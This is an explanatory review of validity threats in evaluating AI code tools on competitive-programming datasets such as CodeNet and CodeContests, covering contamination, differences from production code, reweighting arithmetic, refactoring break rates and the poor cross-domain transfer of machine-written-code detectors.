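# Threats to validity in evaluating AI code tools on competitive-programming corpora: representativeness, language scope and annotator agreement

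## What are competitive-programming corpora, and what is a threat to validity?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles within a time limit. Its best-known event, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, dates from 1970, and the website Codeforces now holds weekly contests with tens of thousands of participants. Such sites keep the problems and often the contestants' programs. Researchers have gathered this material into datasets called competitive-programming corpora, which they use to train and test AI code tools that write, repair or compare programs, or work out who or what wrote them.

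Most professional programmers work on production code, which an organisation or open-source project runs, maintains and changes over time. A good score on contest code therefore doesn't show how well a tool would do on production code. A threat to validity is any reason why a study's conclusion might not follow from its data. Three threats are particularly important with contest code. The programs may differ from production code in ways that affect the result, a finding about one programming language may not hold for another, and the labels people assign to code by hand may be inconsistent or wrong.

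### From problem statement to verdict

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces in full "Backspace", a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. The contestant's program receives two strings, s and t. A person types s letter by letter but, in place of any letter, may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program prints YES if some choice of presses leaves exactly t, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb".

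The program gets two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory, and s can have 100,000 letters, so the obvious method of trying all 2^100,000 combinations of presses is too slow. A faster program works from the right-hand end. If the last letters of s and t match, it removes both. If they differ, it removes the last two letters of s, because pressing Backspace in place of the last letter also deletes the one before it. With "ababa" and "bb", the final a does not match b, which leaves "aba". The next a does not match either, which leaves "a". That also fails to match, and s runs out, so the answer is NO after three comparisons. More than 13,000 users have solved the problem, according to the Codeforces problem list.

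An online judge is a system that accepts or rejects each submitted program by running it on hidden tests under time and memory limits. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) divides the procedure into submission, assessment and scoring. The judge compiles the program, runs it on every test case, and combines the outcomes into a score. For the problem "Backspace", contestants see one example input with four short cases, but the hidden tests are much longer and cover edge cases.

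Codeforces' default rules, which its founder posted under the name MikeMirzayanov, affect how contestants write code as well as how the contest runs. A program must fit in a single file and may not use the network, start other processes or open a window. It passes a test if it exits normally, stays within the limits and prints the right answer. During the contest, the judge runs only a small set of "pretests", and rivals can try to break a solution with their own test, which is called a hack. The main tests run after the contest closes.

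The judge returns a verdict, such as accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded or runtime error. Researchers like verdicts because they provide labels without manual annotation, but a verdict may not capture everything wrong with a program. Kattis' *List of possible judgements*, the help page of another online judge, explains that judging stops at the first error, so a program with the verdict "wrong answer" may also be too slow, and one that ran out of time might also have produced a wrong answer. Codeflaws' *defect table*, which catalogues bugs from rejected Codeforces submissions, uses the verdict as the type of error. This is a reasonable record of the first failure, but a less reliable diagnosis of all the program's faults. "Accepted" means only that the program passed the tests it was given.

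### The main corpora

CodeNet is the largest of the widely used corpora. Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021) built it at IBM from two Japanese online judges, AIZU and AtCoder. Li and colleagues assembled CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. Researchers collected GCJ from the archive of submissions to Google Code Jam, a yearly contest that Google ran. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) designed LiveCodeBench, the newest of the four, as a benchmark that grows as new contests take place.

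| Corpus | Where the material comes from | Size | Languages | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | AIZU, AtCoder | 4,053 problems; 13.9 million submissions | 55, with C++ at 57% of submissions | Problem statement, verdict, run time, memory, code size, date, anonymised submitter; test data for about half the problems |
| CodeContests | Codeforces, plus older datasets | 13,610 problems, most with hundreds of submissions | C++, Python, Java | Problem statement, correct and incorrect submissions, example, hidden and generated tests; difficulty ratings and topic tags for Codeforces problems |
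| GCJ | Google Code Jam, 2008–2020 | 332 problems; about 2.4 million programs | 20 | The programs, without verdicts, other metadata or tests |
| LiveCodeBench | LeetCode, AtCoder, Codeforces, May 2023–August 2024 | 612 problems | Sample programs in Python | Problem statement, tests, contest date, reference solution where one is available |

Many submissions in these corpora are failed attempts. In CodeNet, 53.6 percent of submissions have the verdict "accepted" and 29.5 percent "wrong answer". In the training set of CodeContests, only 27 percent of the C++ submissions are correct. CodeNet's language count overstates its variety, since six of its 55 languages account for 95 percent of the submissions.

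Puri and colleagues report that most samples in their corpus are a single file with a single function, and that the problems are at high-school or early college level. They call the dataset unsuitable for anyone looking for enterprise programming interfaces or advanced design patterns. Readers can easily miss this warning when other papers report results on the corpus.

### Which tools use the problems, and which use the programs

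Evaluating a code generator requires only the problems and their tests, not human solutions. The model reads a problem statement and writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes the tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model's first program solves. Jain and colleagues use the same material for three more tasks: repairing the model's own failed program, predicting what a given program will output, and predicting the correct output for a test from the problem statement alone.

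Other tools work on the submitted programs. Puri and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which problem a program solves, and similarity detectors that count two programs as alike if they solve the same problem. In *DePro*, Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026) tested an AI debugger on faulty programs that Codeforces users had submitted. The AI judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tries to predict the real judge's verdict. It can write and run its own tests but never sees the official ones, and its accuracy is how often its verdict matches the real one. Refactoring tools need existing programs to rewrite, authorship classifiers need several programs by each person, and detectors of machine-written code need human code for comparison.

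The kind of tool determines which part of the corpus has to be representative. Evaluating a code generator requires contest *tasks* that resemble the ones programmers face at work, while evaluating a classifier or a debugger requires contest *programs* that resemble the ones the tool will process. A corpus could have representative tasks but unrepresentative programs, or the reverse.

### Why researchers choose contest data

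The strongest attraction of these corpora is their tests. Checking by hand whether a program is correct is slow and open to dispute, whereas a judge's tests take seconds and produce the same result for every research group.

Contest data also contains many independent solutions to the same task, which ordinary repositories rarely do. Puri and colleagues extracted from CodeNet a C++ benchmark of 1,000 problems with 500 programs each, after removing near-duplicates. Researchers can therefore study style, speed or mistakes while holding the task constant. The four corpora above are also open to anyone, whereas companies seldom publish their code. Parvez and colleagues add that contest problems suit the study of debugging because they span many domains and require efficiency as well as correctness.

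The remaining advantage is that the problems are dated, which is perhaps the most important advantage for evaluating language models. A test problem or its solution may have appeared in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Contest problems are new on the day of the contest, so a researcher can guard against contamination by testing a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Li and colleagues measured the effect of splitting problems by date. They took one solution from each training problem and submitted all of them, unchanged, to the validation problems. These solutions solved 4.1 percent of the validation set when the problems were split at random, and none when every training problem predated every validation problem.

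Jain and colleagues found the same fault in finished models. A DeepSeek model released in September 2023 did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023 than on earlier ones, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet showed similar drops around their own cutoff dates. Jain and colleagues take these drops as a sign of likely contamination. That seems the natural reading, though a run of harder contests could account for part of any single drop. The protection also ends for a model whose training data runs past August 2024, because all 612 problems in the table are older than its cutoff.

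### Four kinds of validity

Software engineering borrowed its vocabulary for these problems from social science. The methodologists Campbell and Stanley introduced internal and external validity, and Cook and Campbell later added construct and conclusion validity (Lago, Runeson and colleagues, 2024, *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*). In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) summarize the definitions now in common use.

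Construct validity concerns whether a study measures what it says it measures. Code quality, for example, is a construct that can't be measured directly, so researchers rely on indicators of it. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2023) lists three ways this can go wrong. The concept may be poorly defined, the indicators may cover too little of it, or they may systematically misrepresent it. Suppose a study ranks code generators by "code quality" and uses the accepted verdict as its only indicator. That verdict covers only correctness and speed, so a program that is hard to maintain because it is full of one-letter variable names would still get full marks.

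Internal validity is the extent to which a study correctly identifies the cause of its result. A study may report that model A beats model B on CodeContests because of A's new training method. If A's training data included the test problems, the method may have contributed nothing. This overlap, called contamination, is the persistent threat to internal validity in contest data.

A result has external validity if it holds for code, languages, tools or people outside the study. A bug detector trained on single-file programs that read input, print an answer and exit may do much worse on a web service with 2,000 files, even if the study of the detector is otherwise flawless.

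Conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the statistical claim. Parvez and colleagues report that their debugger fixed all 13 of the faulty programs they gave it, which is a good result on a small sample. If the tool's true success rate were 80 percent and the cases were independent, it would still fix all 13 about 5.5 percent of the time (0.8^13). The 13 programs also come from only six problems, so they provide less evidence than 13 unrelated programs would.

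Representativeness, the degree to which contest code matches the code a claim is about, belongs mainly under external validity, as does language scope. The classification depends on how the claim is worded. Sjøberg and Bergersen treat the choice of study material as a matter of external validity unless the material is itself one of the concepts in the research question. If a paper reports that "our tool finds bugs in Codeforces submissions" and generalizes to other code, the threat is to external validity. If a paper claims to measure "real-world debugging ability" and uses Codeforces submissions as the indicator, the threat is to construct validity, and a larger sample of submissions will not remove it.

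Poor labels can undermine two kinds of validity. If two annotators often disagree, their labels are noisy, which can hide a real difference between two tools or produce a false one. This threatens conclusion validity, so papers report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. If the annotators agree but are both mistaken, the ground truth (the answers treated as correct when a tool is scored) is wrong. The tool's score then measures how closely it reproduces the annotators' shared error, which is a failure of construct validity.

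### The "threats to validity" section

Most empirical papers in software engineering discuss threats to validity in a separate section near the end. According to Lago and colleagues, this section should tell readers what could have influenced the findings, and what the authors did about it or why they could do nothing. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) also recommends naming the threats that remain and estimating how likely each is to have changed the result.

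Few papers do this. Lago and colleagues read 91 papers that won distinguished-paper awards at the field's leading conference between 2014 and 2023. They judged that 20 discussed threats in depth, 51 shallowly and 20 not at all, with no improvement over the decade. The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because "shallow" is a judgement and each of the four authors classified a quarter of the papers after a joint trial on three. The overall result agrees with Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023), a group that shares members with Lago's, who complained that threats-to-validity sections are mostly "laundry-lists" with little connection to the study.

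Only 4 of the 91 papers discussed conclusion validity, against 34 for internal and 29 for external. *Controlled Experiments with Student Participants in Software Engineering* (2017) found much higher rates among the student experiments it reviewed, but in a similar order. About nine reports in ten covered external and internal validity, 73 percent covered construct validity and 64 percent covered conclusion validity. Authors thus most often skip construct and conclusion validity, the two kinds that bear on label quality. When they do address construct validity, they often mean something else by it. Sjøberg and Bergersen split the construct-validity passages of 83 journal articles into 310 segments and found that three-fifths dealt with other topics, most often internal validity.

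Research that involves AI also often leaves out threats to validity. Gomes and colleagues examined 69 research tasks in which software engineering researchers had used a language model, for instance to classify data, and found that the papers mentioned a threat from the model for only 30 of them. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, surveyed 24 studies of AI code-review tools and found that they rarely addressed temporal bias, the error of letting a tool learn from data newer than its test cases.

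The DePro paper has a short threats section that covers all four headings but leaves readers to find some of the threats themselves. Under internal validity, it correctly names contamination. Under construct validity, it says that the procedures are documented and the prompts are public, which helps others repeat the study but doesn't show whether the measures capture debugging skill. Under external validity, it points to the variety of Codeforces users in the sample but doesn't mention production code, although the paper acknowledges elsewhere that real systems rarely come with failing tests. Two programmers scored how closely the model's approach matched each human's, from 1 to 5, and the paper averages their scores without reporting how often they agreed.

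The authors leave out the most serious threat, which comes from how they chose the 13 test cases. They picked cases that an unaided language model had struggled with, needing four attempts on average, compared with 1.8 across the full set of 100. They then report that DePro cut the number of attempts by 64 percent. Language models' results vary from run to run, so cases picked for a bad first run will tend to go better on a second, with or without a new tool. If the baseline is those same first runs, as it appears to be, some of the 64 percent is due to the selection. Running the unaided model again on the 13 programs would show how much.

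## How does contest code differ from production code?

Contest programs are far smaller than production systems, and no other code depends on them. Researchers have measured both differences fairly well, but the evidence on naming, comments and working conditions is mostly descriptive.

### Size

For *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) downloaded 31,736 programs that people had submitted to 22 Codeforces problems. The median length was 36 lines for C++ programs and 11 for Python programs. Thirteen of the 22 problems had the lowest difficulty rating in the set, so a harder selection would probably give longer programs.

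Production projects are much larger than contest programs. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 500 popular Python projects, which average 238 files and 46,313 lines. Medians, which a few very large projects barely affect, are large too. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, draws on 200 repositories with a median of 50 code files and 8,635 lines. The largest, the PHP interpreter, has 1.97 million lines.

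Single production files are closer in length to contest programs than whole projects are. At the three companies in *Clean Code In Practice* (2025), about three-quarters of source files had no more than 600 lines. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (2018) reports that roughly a third of the code is in files of more than 750 lines. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of files and the second a share of lines, and long files contain more of the lines. A contest program can therefore resemble a short production file, but it isn't part of a larger project.

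### Dependencies and libraries

A function is standalone if it uses only the language's built-in features and public libraries, and non-standalone if it also relies on code defined elsewhere in the same project. In 500 Python projects containing over a million functions, 73 percent of functions were non-standalone. These had an average of 3.22 project dependencies each, about 30 percent of which were in another file.

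Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, found that a similar share of functions, over 70 percent, depend on other code in the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. Their definition is broader because it also counts third-party libraries as dependencies. In *RealBench* (2026), which covers 61 repositories, the share is 55 percent overall but 74 percent in repositories of at least 2,000 lines. About 70 percent is thus a fair working figure for large, popular projects and probably too high for small ones.

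A contest program may call its own helper functions, but the single-file rule means it never calls code in another project file. There is some evidence that this difference affects how well tools perform. On the CoderEval tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo had a pass@1 of 35.9 percent for standalone Python functions and 15.5 percent for non-standalone ones. In Java, the figures were 64.9 and 19.7 percent. The model is now several generations old. The prompts also did not include the surrounding project code, so part of the gap reflects missing information.

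Production code also uses more outside libraries. Most ProgramBench repositories have a file listing the packages they need, and the median list has 17 entries. A contest program can import only what the judge has installed. This is one reason Puri and colleagues warn about enterprise interfaces and design patterns. Yet their introduction motivates the dataset with enterprise code that large teams have written over many years, and the warning rules out much of that code.

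### What the programs do

Every CodeNet sample reads test input and prints a result. Production tasks seldom have this form. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) uses a typical production task from Genie, an open-source system of about 117,000 lines that launches computing jobs. Genie already times each launch and records whether it failed. The task is to also record which stage failed, so that operators can filter failures on a dashboard. The programmer has to find every path on which a launch can fail, tag each failure with the innermost stage responsible, and leave successful launches unchanged. This mostly requires understanding the existing system, rather than the clever algorithm needed for the "Backspace" problem.

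The work that developers give to AI is also more varied than contest problems. In *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues searched popular GitHub projects for code whose comments credited ChatGPT or Copilot, and adapted it into 417 problems. Some are algorithmic, but others involve file handling, network programming, graphics or web front ends.

### Names, comments, authors and maintenance

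Contest judges do not grade style, and many contestants name their variables a, b, n or arr. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) presents a course design that gives students bonus credit for tidying their solutions, renaming variables and adding comments, to separate "code that wins a contest" from "code that communicates".

Contest and production code may differ less in their comments than one would expect. Puri and colleagues warn that CodeNet programs may have few comments and that these may be in many human languages, but they give no count. Production code often lacks comments too, as the 2018 study of open-source projects found that about three-quarters of public code elements, the parts meant for use by other code, had none.

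Time pressure in contests encourages programmers to rely on habit. A round of Kick Start, a former Google contest, lasted three hours, and contestants often reuse their own code for reading input and printing output. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) lists this reused code, along with debugging idioms and favourite data structures, among the patterns that make contest authors easy to tell apart. Some Google Code Jam files even contain an automatically generated comment naming the author, according to *OCEAN* (2024). In production, programmers add code to files that colleagues also edit, and *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) notes that this may blur individual style. An authorship classifier can therefore lose accuracy on other code if it relies on clues that are stronger in contest code.

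AI coding agents now write some production code. Trivedi and Schmitt cite a 2026 survey of 128,018 GitHub projects in which 22 to 29 percent showed traces of these agents. GCJ ends in 2020 and CodeNet dates from 2021, so neither reflects this change.

A contest program has usually served its purpose once the judge accepts it, whereas production code has to support later changes. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests this by giving agents a follow-up task that builds on either a person's or an agent's solution to an earlier task. Building on agent code lowered the success rate more often than building on human code, with gaps of up to 13.1 percent. Contest problems have no follow-up tasks, so a contest corpus can't show whether a solution is hard to build on.

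### Which code is the result supposed to describe?

A study's target population is all the code that its conclusion is about. Its sampling frame is the collection from which the researchers draw their sample. Researchers might draw conclusions about "Python code" from a random sample of CodeContests. Random selection makes the sample resemble CodeContests, which may still differ from other Python code.

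"Production code" is too vague to serve as a target population. The DevEval figures describe popular Python packages that have unit tests, and RealisticCodeBench covers code that developers openly credited to an AI tool. A bank's private payment system belongs to neither group. If a study names the kind of code it targets, readers can check which differences from contest code matter.

When the frame contains every kind of code in the target population but in the wrong proportions, reweighting can correct the result. The researcher measures accuracy separately for each kind, multiplies each figure by that kind's share of the target population, and adds up the products.

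A hypothetical tool is 95 percent accurate on standalone code and 70 percent accurate on code that calls project code. If 95 percent of the test sample is standalone, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.75 percent. If only 30 percent of the target code is standalone, the expected accuracy is 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 70 = 77.5 percent. The change in mix alone lowers accuracy by 16.25 percentage points.

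This calculation assumes that accuracy on each kind of call stays the same outside the sample. Calls to project code may be easier to handle in a small hobby project than in a bank's system, and if so, the 70 percent would be too high for the bank.

Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. If the test sample has 200 programs, only ten call project code, and 70 percent accuracy on those means seven correct. The standard error of that accuracy, a measure of how far it is likely to be off by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Because these ten programs carry 70 percent of the weight after reweighting, the standard error of the overall result rises from about 2 points to about 10.

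Reweighting fails if a kind of code is absent from the sample, because there is no accuracy figure to multiply. If every test program is standalone, the estimate for the target is 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × x, where x is the unknown accuracy on code that calls project code. Since x could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, overall accuracy could range from 28.5 to 98.5 percent. Testing more standalone programs would not narrow this range much.

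Data from real repositories can also lack functions that depend on surrounding code. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) tests detectors on Python functions from GitHub but keeps only standalone ones, because older models often returned placeholders or fragments for functions that weren't. This excludes the kind of function that makes up most of a large project.

### A worked case: AI refactoring of 5,000 contest programs

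Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked whether code that is easy for people to maintain is also easier for AI to change safely. They measured ease of maintenance with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file has code smells such as deep nesting or overly complex functions. A score of 9 or more counts as healthy. Borg and Tornhill work at CodeScene, whose product computes the score.

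The researchers began with the 13,210,440 solutions in CodeContests. Keeping only Python 3 left 1,502,532, and removing identical copies left 1,390,531. They then dropped every program without a detected code smell, since removing smells is a realistic goal for refactoring. That left 88,156 programs, or 6 percent. After stripping comments, they kept programs of 60 to 120 lines, partly to stop length from distorting the comparison, and 18,074 remained. From these they drew 2,500 healthy and 2,500 unhealthy programs at random, skipping any that failed its tests or closely resembled one already chosen.

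The sample is deliberately unrepresentative even of contest code. Only 1.3 percent of the distinct Python solutions met the requirements for smells and length, and the shortest eligible program is more than five times as long as the median Python program that Lertbanjongngam and colleagues found. The even split between healthy and unhealthy programs is also artificial. These choices suit a comparison of the two groups but make the overall failure rate hard to interpret.

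CodeHealth must also miss some of what makes contest code hard to maintain, because 94 percent of distinct Python solutions have no detected smell. Borg and colleagues note that renaming variables rarely changes the score, so a short program full of one-letter names can count as perfectly healthy.

Each AI system was told to refactor the programs, which means improving their design without changing what they do. A refactoring counted as broken if the new program failed any of the problem's tests. Five medium-sized open-weight models refactored all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, a coding agent running on that model, refactored only 1,000 because of the cost.

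| System | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Relative reduction on healthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% (not significant) |
| Qwen | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| GPT (gpt-oss-20b) | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |

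All seven systems broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, and for the five medium-sized models the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The CodeHealth score is still a poor predictor of whether refactoring a particular program will break it. Simple decision trees that combined CodeHealth with program length and the model's uncertainty scored between 0.54 and 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating broken from working refactorings.

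Claude Code's low break rate is partly due to how cautious its changes were. In more than 60 percent of its successful refactorings, the CodeHealth score did not change, and the agent often did little more than rename variables and tidy the layout. An instruction to make bigger changes might have produced more improvements and more failures.

*Triage* (2026), which proposes sending clean code to cheap models and messy code to expensive ones, interprets the Claude Code result as a sign that code health matters less for strong systems. The data are too weak to support that interpretation. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 59 percent fewer failures on healthy code to 31 percent more, so it includes effects as large as any in the table.

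Borg and colleagues acknowledge that in competitive programming "maintainability barely matters", that some of the programs would never enter a production repository, and that the code is far from what most developers write for a living. They briefly defend its use as "a meaningful lens" on whether code suits AI, and they plan to study production code next.

In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a follow-up on CodeContests, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues give a fuller defence. They argue that all kinds of code have nesting and complexity and that their corpus spans many quality levels, so differences between those levels are meaningful even if the absolute scores don't carry over. The point about nesting is reasonable. Their argument that their scores resemble those in earlier work is weaker, because the studies they cite vary so widely that many results would fit.

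The claim about quality levels holds less well for the original 5,000 Python programs. In Wirdemann and colleagues' breakdown, 2,185 of the 2,500 unhealthy programs scored between 8 and 9, and only 38 scored below 7. Real repositories contain much worse code. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, studied 465 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and deliberately included many that touched unhealthy files. The median score in their lowest group was 2.8. Borg and colleagues' experiment provides almost no evidence about such code, and reweighting the results can't make up for that.

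### Levels and relations

Wirdemann and colleagues' defence amounts to saying that relations found in contest code, such as "healthier code breaks less often", carry over to production code better than levels, such as "about 5 percent of refactorings break".

There is good reason to expect the relation between code health and break rate to hold in production code, even if the rates themselves change. If production code were harder for every model and doubled all of Qwen's break rates, healthy code would break 38.6 percent of the time and unhealthy code 55.6 percent. Both rates would be far above the contest results, but the rate for healthy code would still be 31 percent lower than the rate for unhealthy code. The relation would reverse only if the move to production raised the break rate of healthy code by at least 8.5 percentage points more than that of unhealthy code.

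Healthy code tends to divide work among small functions, and in a large project many other files may call them. A model that changes one of these functions could break a caller that wasn't in its input. With a single-file contest program, the input includes every caller, so contest data may overstate the benefits of healthy code.

Borg and colleagues' table suggests that relations are more stable than absolute rates, at least across models. Break rates on healthy code range from 4 to 54 percent, but the difference between healthy and unhealthy code always runs in the same direction. The relation weakened on a new task, writing unit tests for contest programs. Wirdemann and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-Coder, and checked how often its tests caught deliberately planted errors. Healthier code went with better tests, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34 depending on the language,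 and the Python correlation was no longer significant after controlling for program length.

Real repositories are a harder test. Trivedi and Schmitt, who work at SonarSource, which makes code-quality tools, built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had cleaner code. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs. It passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code, so cleaner code did not visibly improve its success.

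This result doesn't refute Borg and colleagues, because the tasks involved adding new features, a different tool measured cleanliness, and an agent that already passes over 90 percent of tests has little room to improve. The result also doesn't cover medium-sized models, where the contest effect was clearest. But it gives no support for extending the relation to strong agents in real projects. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues mention another study on real GitHub issues, in which the correlation between a different maintainability score and agents' success varied by model.

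The relation between code quality and cost has held up better outside contest code. In Wirdemann and colleagues' contest data, the least healthy Java and C++ files contained about 45 percent more tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text, than the healthiest. Claude Code used 7 percent fewer input tokens on the cleaner repositories. In the study of pull requests, each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens for AI review and repair, with the same direction in all three models tested.

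The explanation for the saving did not generalize as well from contest programs to pull requests. In the Java and C++ contest programs, unhealthy code used more tokens even when files had the same number of lines. In the pull requests, the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for file size. The pull-request data therefore give little reason to expect that simplifying code without shortening the files would save tokens, although the contest results alone might suggest it.

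## Do tools trained on contest code keep their accuracy on other code?

Program classifiers trained on contest code usually lose accuracy on other code, and the losses can be very large. The best evidence concerns detectors of machine-written code and authorship classifiers, both of which are trained directly on submitted programs. Researchers have measured these losses fairly well but have seldom isolated the cause, because the new code differed from the training code in several ways at once. A difference between the data a tool is trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

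### A shared test for detectors

SemEval is a yearly workshop where research teams work on the same language-processing problems with the same data. One of its 2026 problems is whether a detector trained on competitive-programming data can also recognise machine-written code in GitHub repositories (ACL's call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*). Subtask A, in which the detector labels each snippet as human-written or machine-written, had 81 teams (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*).

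The training set has 500,000 snippets of algorithmic code, 91.5 percent of them in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. Slightly more than half are machine-written. The validation set, which teams use to check a system during development, has 100,000 snippets with the same make-up. The test set has 500,000 snippets and adds five languages (Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript) and two domains, research code and production code. The organisers kept the test labels secret but released them for a sample of 1,000 snippets (Khamitov, 2026). Khamitov's master's thesis, *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, compares ten detection methods on this data.

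The official score is macro F1. For machine-written code, precision (P) is the share of flagged snippets that are machine-written, and recall (R) is the share of machine-written snippets that the detector flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for machine-written and human-written code. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5 if the two classes are equally common.

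The organisers' baseline, a detector built on the small code model CodeBERT, scored 0.305 on the test set. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) reports a score of 0.737, which placed sixth. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) reports 0.698, which was tenth on the unofficial leaderboard. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.674, which was in the top 15 percent, so most teams scored lower than that.

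*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) compares the same language models' scores before and after training on the contest snippets, which shows the effect of the training.

| Model | Validation, before training | Validation, after | Test, before training | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.523 | 0.991 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.530 | 0.994 | 0.508 | 0.760 |
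| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.359 | 0.996 | 0.449 | 0.789 |

After training, the three detectors' validation scores are almost identical, but their test scores range from 0.450 to 0.789. A team that tested only on contest code could not have distinguished the detector that barely transfers from the two that transfer fairly well. For the smallest model, training added 0.468 to the validation score but only 0.014 to the test score, so nearly all of the gain was specific to the training source.

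Berdichevsky and colleagues found that a second pass over the data consistently lowered the test score, and that larger training steps tended to raise scores on contest code but lower them on other code. The score of 0.789 comes from their best run, and the entry they mark as official scored 0.730.

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a higher test score of 0.845, down from 0.993 in validation. The test score is hard to interpret because they give no rank and report accuracy and per-class results, which require labels, although Skurla and colleagues write that the organisers never released the official labels. The per-class results also imply an accuracy of about 0.85, not the reported 0.892, and a test set that is half machine-written, whereas the organisers' labelled sample is 22.3 percent machine-written. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, 0.789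 is the safer figure for what a good detector achieved.

Even if its reported score is accurate, the 0.845 detector would be hard to use. It caught 94 percent of machine-written snippets but also flagged 24 percent of human-written ones. At those rates, in a repository of 1,000 files, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag 94 machine-written files and 216 human-written ones, so about 70 percent of the flagged files would be false positives.

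### Why some detectors do worse than guessing

The labelled sample has 777 human-written and 223 machine-written snippets. On this sample, a coin toss would have a macro F1 of about 0.46, and labelling every snippet as human-written would score 0.44. Several detectors scored far below both, which is possible only if they labelled much of the human-written code as machine-written.

*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports a CodeBERT detector whose F1 fell from 0.9935 on the training data to 0.3532 on unseen languages and domains, where its precision was 0.2210 and its recall was 0.8789. The F1 formula gives exactly 0.3532 for that precision and recall, so the score is the F1 for machine-written code alone, not a macro F1. It therefore doesn't show that the team beat the organisers' baseline of 0.305.

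The F1 for human-written code can be calculated if the figures come from the labelled sample, which they fit exactly. Flagging 196 of the 223 machine-written snippets gives a recall of 0.8789, and 887 flags in total give a precision of 196/887 = 0.2210. The other 691 flagged snippets must then be human-written, leaving only 86 human snippets labelled correctly. The F1 for human code is 2 × 86 / (2 × 86 + 691 + 27) = 0.193, which makes the macro F1 about 0.27, below the baseline. The precision also nearly equals the share of machine-written code in the sample, so a flag from this detector was almost no evidence of who wrote the snippet.

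Khamitov attributes part of the general collapse to the change in that share, from 52.3 percent in training to 22.3 percent in the sample. The change by itself can't have lowered macro F1 much. A detector that still labelled 99 percent of each class correctly would have a macro F1 of about 0.99 on the sample, so the error rates must have risen.

Length may be one reason. Ispas and Nisioi report that machine-written training snippets average 1,053 characters and human-written ones 600. Overall, snippets average 837 characters in the training data and 1,421 in the test data. A detector that learned to associate length with machines would flag long human programs as machine-written, which is the error Team Duo's detector made. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though, and in the C++ and Java training data, human-written code is longer than machine-written code.

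Some of the failing detectors could distinguish machine-written from human-written code better than their scores suggest. A detector gives each snippet a number and labels it machine-written if that number reaches a threshold. Skurla and colleagues' best model had a macro F1 of 0.480 with the usual threshold of 0.5, but 0.698 when they counted a snippet as machine-written only if it received the highest possible number. The model ranked snippets reasonably well but gave far too many of them high numbers.

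Choosing a good threshold requires some knowledge of the new code, however. With a better threshold, one of Khamitov's detectors, which used only features of program structure, rose from 0.314 to 0.549 on the labelled sample, but it scored 0.467 on the full test set. Part of the gain probably came from fitting those 1,000 snippets. Skurla and colleagues also used the sample, with the organisers' permission, to decide which version of their model to keep. Scores like these measure transfer with a little help from labelled target data, which someone applying a contest-trained detector to a private repository may not have.

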